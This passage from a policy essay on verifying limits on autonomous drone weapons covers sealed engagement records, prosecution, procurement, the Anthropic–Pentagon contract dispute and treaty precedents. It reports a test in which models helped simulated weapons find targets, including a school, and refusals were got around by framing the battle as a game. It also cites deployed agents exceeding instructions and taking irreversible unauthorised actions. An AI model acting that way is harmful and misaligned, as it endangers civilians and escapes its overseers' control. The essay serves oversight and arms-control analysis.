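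A missing data link is a promising clue that a drone operated without human supervision, as with the Russian drones found in Ukraine without antennas. Current law allows an army to build such a drone. If a cap required every drone with target-seeking software to carry a working link, wreckage without one would be evidence of a breach. The rule would have to exempt drones that fly to fixed coordinates chosen by a human, and investigators would need some of the code to tell the two types apart.

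Altmann suggests two other warning signs: reactions too fast for a human, and swarms that split into more groups than an army could plausibly have operators for. If 300 drones hit separate targets within ten minutes and each approval took one minute, the army would have needed at least 30 operators to approve every strike. If it had only five in the area, it would have to explain how the strikes were approved.

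None of this shows what an operator was thinking. Villar distinguishes control, which includes being able to intervene in time, from judgement, which means working out whether the law allows the attack. An outsider can find evidence of control, but judgement leaves no physical trace.

### A sealed record of every attack

Gubrud and Altmann would check after the attack. Their proposed treaty requires a human decision for each use of force by a remotely operated weapon, and an army would have to keep proof of every decision. In Altmann's version it works like this:

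1. The operator's console records the video and data she saw, her hands on the controls, her commands, and who the responsible operator and commander were. The recording runs from just before she selects the target until shortly after she orders the attack.
2. Software computes a *hash* of the recording, which is a short code that changes if anyone later alters a single bit. Nobody can reconstruct the recording from the hash.
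3. A tamper-resistant device on the console stores the hash and the time. The console also sends them to a similar device on the weapon, which separately logs when the weapon fired. The console's time has to be earlier.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes, while the army keeps the recordings.
5. Months later, when the information no longer helps an enemy, the inspectors request certain recordings and compute the hashes again. If the codes match, nobody has changed the recordings.

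The inspectors could choose attacks at random or ask about suspicious ones. If a share *v* of an army's recorded attacks lacked proper approval and inspectors checked *m* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one breach would be about

1 − (1 − *v*)^*m*

If 2% of attacks lacked approval, checking the recordings of 100 random attacks would give an 87% chance of finding at least one breach, and checking 150 would give 95%. If only one attack in 1,000 lacked approval, 100 checks would find a breach only about 10% of the time. Random checks would therefore catch an army that often skipped approval, but probably not one that skipped it only on a few important nights.

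The records would also miss any drone that the army never registered. Gubrud and Altmann's 2013 paper *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* proposes combining records with routine site inspections and national intelligence, which should reveal any programme large enough to threaten another state. It adds that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which is difficult to hide. That argument is weaker for small drones than for the large robotic aircraft people once pictured. The Russian drones found in Ukraine used a small commercial computer, and an army could test software for such a drone on a modest range or on the battlefield.

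A hash also cannot show that the recording was genuine, since an army could feed staged video to a console and seal that. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command, and Altmann says that researchers still need to study cheating systematically. Weapons that destroy themselves on impact must send their data back just before they hit, so if an enemy is jamming the link, the army may be left with only the console's half of the evidence.

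Inspectors could learn a great deal from the records about the conditions in which people approve strikes. Suppose they found that an operator had approved 90 targets in half an hour, each after 20 seconds, and that her screen showed only a label and a score. They would know that she could not have checked much, even without knowing what she was thinking. A cap that set a minimum checking time, a maximum workload and a right to see the raw video would be enforceable in a way that a requirement for "meaningful human control" is not.

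Gubrud and Altmann intended the records to prove that a human was in the loop, and they work much better for weapons that need a human's approval than for weapons that a human on the loop only supervises. An approval leaves a timestamped command, but a supervisor who doesn't intervene leaves no record, whether watching carefully or asleep. An army could make supervisors press a button every minute to show that they were present, but that would prove only that they were awake. In their 2013 paper, Gubrud and Altmann accept supervision without approval for missile defences, but they would require the system to wait for a human decision for as long as that was safe.

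According to Altmann, armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks, and the extra equipment would cost little compared with the weapons. He sees political will as the main obstacle. It is a large one, because the recordings would expose an army's tactics and mistakes, and the Pentagon has not even published its inquiry into the Minab strike. But an army could start without a treaty. Altmann suggests that it give hashes of its recordings to a trusted intermediary, who could later confirm that a recording was authentic. That would not satisfy an enemy, but it would assure a parliamentary committee investigating a strike on a school that nobody had edited the evidence.

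### Investigating and prosecuting after a strike

After a suspicious strike, the attacking army has the best evidence but little reason to share it. UN investigators can interview witnesses and examine the site, but they cannot make a government hand over its software. The other side may recover the wreckage, though few people will trust its account until independent experts repeat the analysis.

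A duty to keep engagement records would require the army to show that somebody approved a strike, and failing to produce the recording would itself be a breach. Without that duty, investigators have to prove that nobody approved it, which is nearly impossible from outside the army. They would have to make allowances for consoles that the enemy had destroyed, but would soon stop accepting that explanation from an army that lost its recordings only after strikes on civilians.

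Prosecuting a commander under existing law is difficult even with good evidence. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilians intentionally or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A commander who sincerely expected his drone to find soldiers has done neither. Article 28 of the Statute also holds commanders responsible for crimes by their forces that they should have known about and failed to prevent. But a drone cannot commit a crime, so if no human committed one either, the commander may not be liable under Article 28.

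A cap could create a simpler offence. A state could make it a crime to release a weapon without the required supervision, to switch that supervision off or to destroy the record. As with drunk driving, the act would be a crime even if nobody was hurt. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander knew nobody would approve the strikes, not that he wanted civilians to die. The treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions offer a precedent, since they require their members to set penalties for banned activities.

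It is unclear who would prosecute the new offence of ignoring the cap. National prosecutors rarely charge their own commanders over decisions made in battle. The International Criminal Court could not try the offence unless its members added it to the Rome Statute, and the United States, Russia and Israel do not belong to the court. Criminal law would probably work best inside armies that already intend to obey the cap, where officers would know that ignoring it could end their careers.

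A state can also be responsible when no individual is guilty. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) argue that under the rules on state responsibility, an army's acts count as acts of its state, whether a person or a machine carried them out. But this may achieve little. They report that no state has been held accountable for the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. A bereaved family in Zaporizhzhia would have an equally good legal argument against Russia, but it would be just as hard to find a court that could make Russia pay.

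### Reviews and purchases

The lawyers and engineers who conduct a state's own weapons review can examine the software and watch the tests, which outsiders cannot do. But they work for the government that wants the weapon, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does not require them to publish anything. Nayak and colleagues propose making reviews of autonomous cyber weapons compulsory for the Protocol's members, with an independent AI expert on the panel. States would have to submit the findings to the ICRC within 90 days of the weapon being ready.

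The same rule would be useful for drones, even if the ICRC kept the findings confidential and could punish nobody, because it would commit the state to a description of its weapon. If the review described a drone that attacked radars, and investigators later recovered code for attacking people, the government could not easily claim that this had been the lawful design all along.

Buyers have more power than reviewers because they can refuse to pay. A defence ministry could require that a drone's software have no unsupervised mode for attacking people, rather than one that is turned off. It could also require consoles that seal their records and drones that reject unauthorised updates. Soldiers would then need new software, not just a different setting, to remove the operator. These conditions do little if the ministry itself wants the unsupervised mode, or if units near the front write their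 own software.

A treaty could extend the checks to manufacturers in every member state. Human Rights Watch (2020) observes that existing law focuses on how armies use weapons, while a new treaty could also cover development and production. Inspectors would then have a reason to visit factories, and companies could no longer openly advertise forbidden products at arms fairs.

The Pentagon has recently used its buying power against such limits. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, one of the Pentagon's main AI suppliers, refused to accept this term.

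### Anthropic's two red lines

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year defence agreement worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a usage policy for defence work that permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the defence department used Claude. The defence version gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

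So Anthropic was relying on its customer's word even before their dispute. In autumn 2025 the department asked it to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet conduct such warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do, and that AI had made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

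At first, the department did not claim that Claude was unsafe. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that the military needed full access to Anthropic's models if it was to include them in its sensitive systems. He added that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

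Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

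Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for public criticism, had not given it a proper hearing first, and had no good grounds for fearing sabotage. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude inside military systems. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin also noted that the department was free to choose a different supplier.

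On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think this law required a bad motive, while the dissenting judge thought it did. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the question as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but not out of the rest of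 the government.

The case is still pending. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

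Other laboratories made it easier for the department to do without Anthropic. xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful uses" before the deadline, and OpenAI announced its own agreement soon after. OpenAI says its contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause sounds similar to Anthropic's limit but adds little to the department's existing prohibitions, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to approve or watch each strike.

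### What suppliers can enforce

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues against Anthropic on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he objects to a supplier of essential software keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders would be unsure whether the software would work when they needed it.

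This worry is reasonable for software that might refuse in the middle of a battle, but weaker for a written condition that the supplier can neither monitor nor enforce. There is also a democratic objection, since nobody elected Amodei and a company that sets a humane limit this year could remove it next year or set a worse one. Supporters of a cap should therefore want a legislature to set it. If Congress did so, a contract for "any lawful use" would exclude the forbidden uses, and no supplier would have to defend the limit alone.

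Until then, suppliers are weak enforcers. They see little of what the customer does, their main penalty is to stop supplying, and the customer can turn to a competitor. A limit that exists only on paper does not stop anyone, but under the September ruling, building one into the model can help the department justify excluding the supplier. If the ruling stands, companies that want defence contracts have a good reason to leave out restrictions the department has not requested.

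Built-in restrictions may not hold. The evaluation company Vals tested whether leading models would help autonomous weapons find targets in simulated battles. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, the models seldom refused, and testers could often persuade those that did by presenting the battle as a game. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school at Minab as a target in 69% of trials, more often than any other model, although the satellite images it received showed the dividing wall. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said it was developing more safeguards. The test shows that a model's behaviour can differ greatly from its company's rules, but not that Claude chose the school in the real attack.

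A cap that exists only as an instruction to an AI system is also unreliable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) recounts that deployed AI agents have exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions without authorisation. California has sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks, including one on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. If a drone physically cannot fire without a signed command from the operator's console, the limit on firing does not depend on the model following its instructions.

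Suppliers other than large AI companies also matter. A drone that recognises petrol tanks needs only a small image-recognition program, which an army can train itself, and a chip, which it can buy through middlemen, so refusing to supply Claude or ChatGPT would not have stopped the drone in Zaporizhzhia.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

States have complied with some weapons bans without inspectors. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. It allows lasers that measure distances or mark targets, which can also damage eyes, but requires armies to take feasible precautions when using them. The protocol has no system for checking compliance, yet Gubrud and Altmann list it among the agreements that states regularly respect.

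The laser ban is an encouraging precedent because it also separates permitted from forbidden devices partly by what their designers intended. But armies gave up little by accepting it, since they had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier. A drone that keeps attacking when the enemy jams its link is much more useful to them than a banned laser, so the ban does not show that armies will obey an unchecked rule limiting a weapon they depend on.

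The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines has more provisions for checking compliance. Members report on the stocks they are destroying and can ask for an inquiry into a suspected breach. Gubrud and Altmann give much of the credit to the Landmine Monitor, a project run by non-governmental organisations that has become the treaty's unofficial verification system. Its work is easier because mines are physical objects that people can count in a warehouse or dig out of a field.

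None of these checks could stop members from leaving. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. None had been caught cheating, and all gave the six months' notice that the treaty requires and said they might need mines against Russia. The treaty does not let a state complete its withdrawal while it is at war, so Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the ban, which the treaty does not provide for.

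A cap on autonomy would be even more exposed to this pressure. Finland had destroyed its anti-personnel mines and had to obtain new ones, so its neighbours had time to react. A state that left a treaty on supervision might need only a software update, and could have it ready before giving notice. Verification cannot prevent this, because the state would not be hiding anything. Negotiators could reduce the temptation to leave by excluding the weapons a threatened country would most want to keep, such as interceptors, and by barring withdrawal during a war.

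### Banning a weapon or regulating its use

A ban on a kind of weapon, like the one in the landmine treaty, is easier to police than a rule about how armies use it if the banned weapon looks different from the permitted ones. Gubrud and Altmann say that a ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be straightforward to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and gun mounts. But around 40 countries already had armed drones by 2024, and Altmann does not expect them to give these up.

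A ban on autonomous weapons in general loses most of that advantage, since a banned drone may look the same as a permitted one. Some rules on use would be easier to check. If a treaty banned unsupervised weapons in towns, anyone with a phone could photograph the wreckage of one in a street. Investigators would still have to show that the drone was unsupervised and had not gone astray, but they would have a specific incident to examine. A rule that a human must approve each strike is harder to check and needs records. A rule that the human must really think about each strike can be checked only by looking at the time and information she had.

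A ban on a kind of weapon is still useful before a war because, unlike a rule on use, it gives purchasing officials, export authorities and engineers a forbidden product to refuse. States could apply both kinds of rule to drones that attack people. They could forbid manufacturers to include a mode for attacking people without supervision, and require armies to keep a sealed record of the approval for each strike. If such a drone killed the man with the pipe, investigators could check the recovered code for the forbidden mode and see whether the approval record was missing. An army that wanted to hide what had happened would have to cover up both kinds of evidence.
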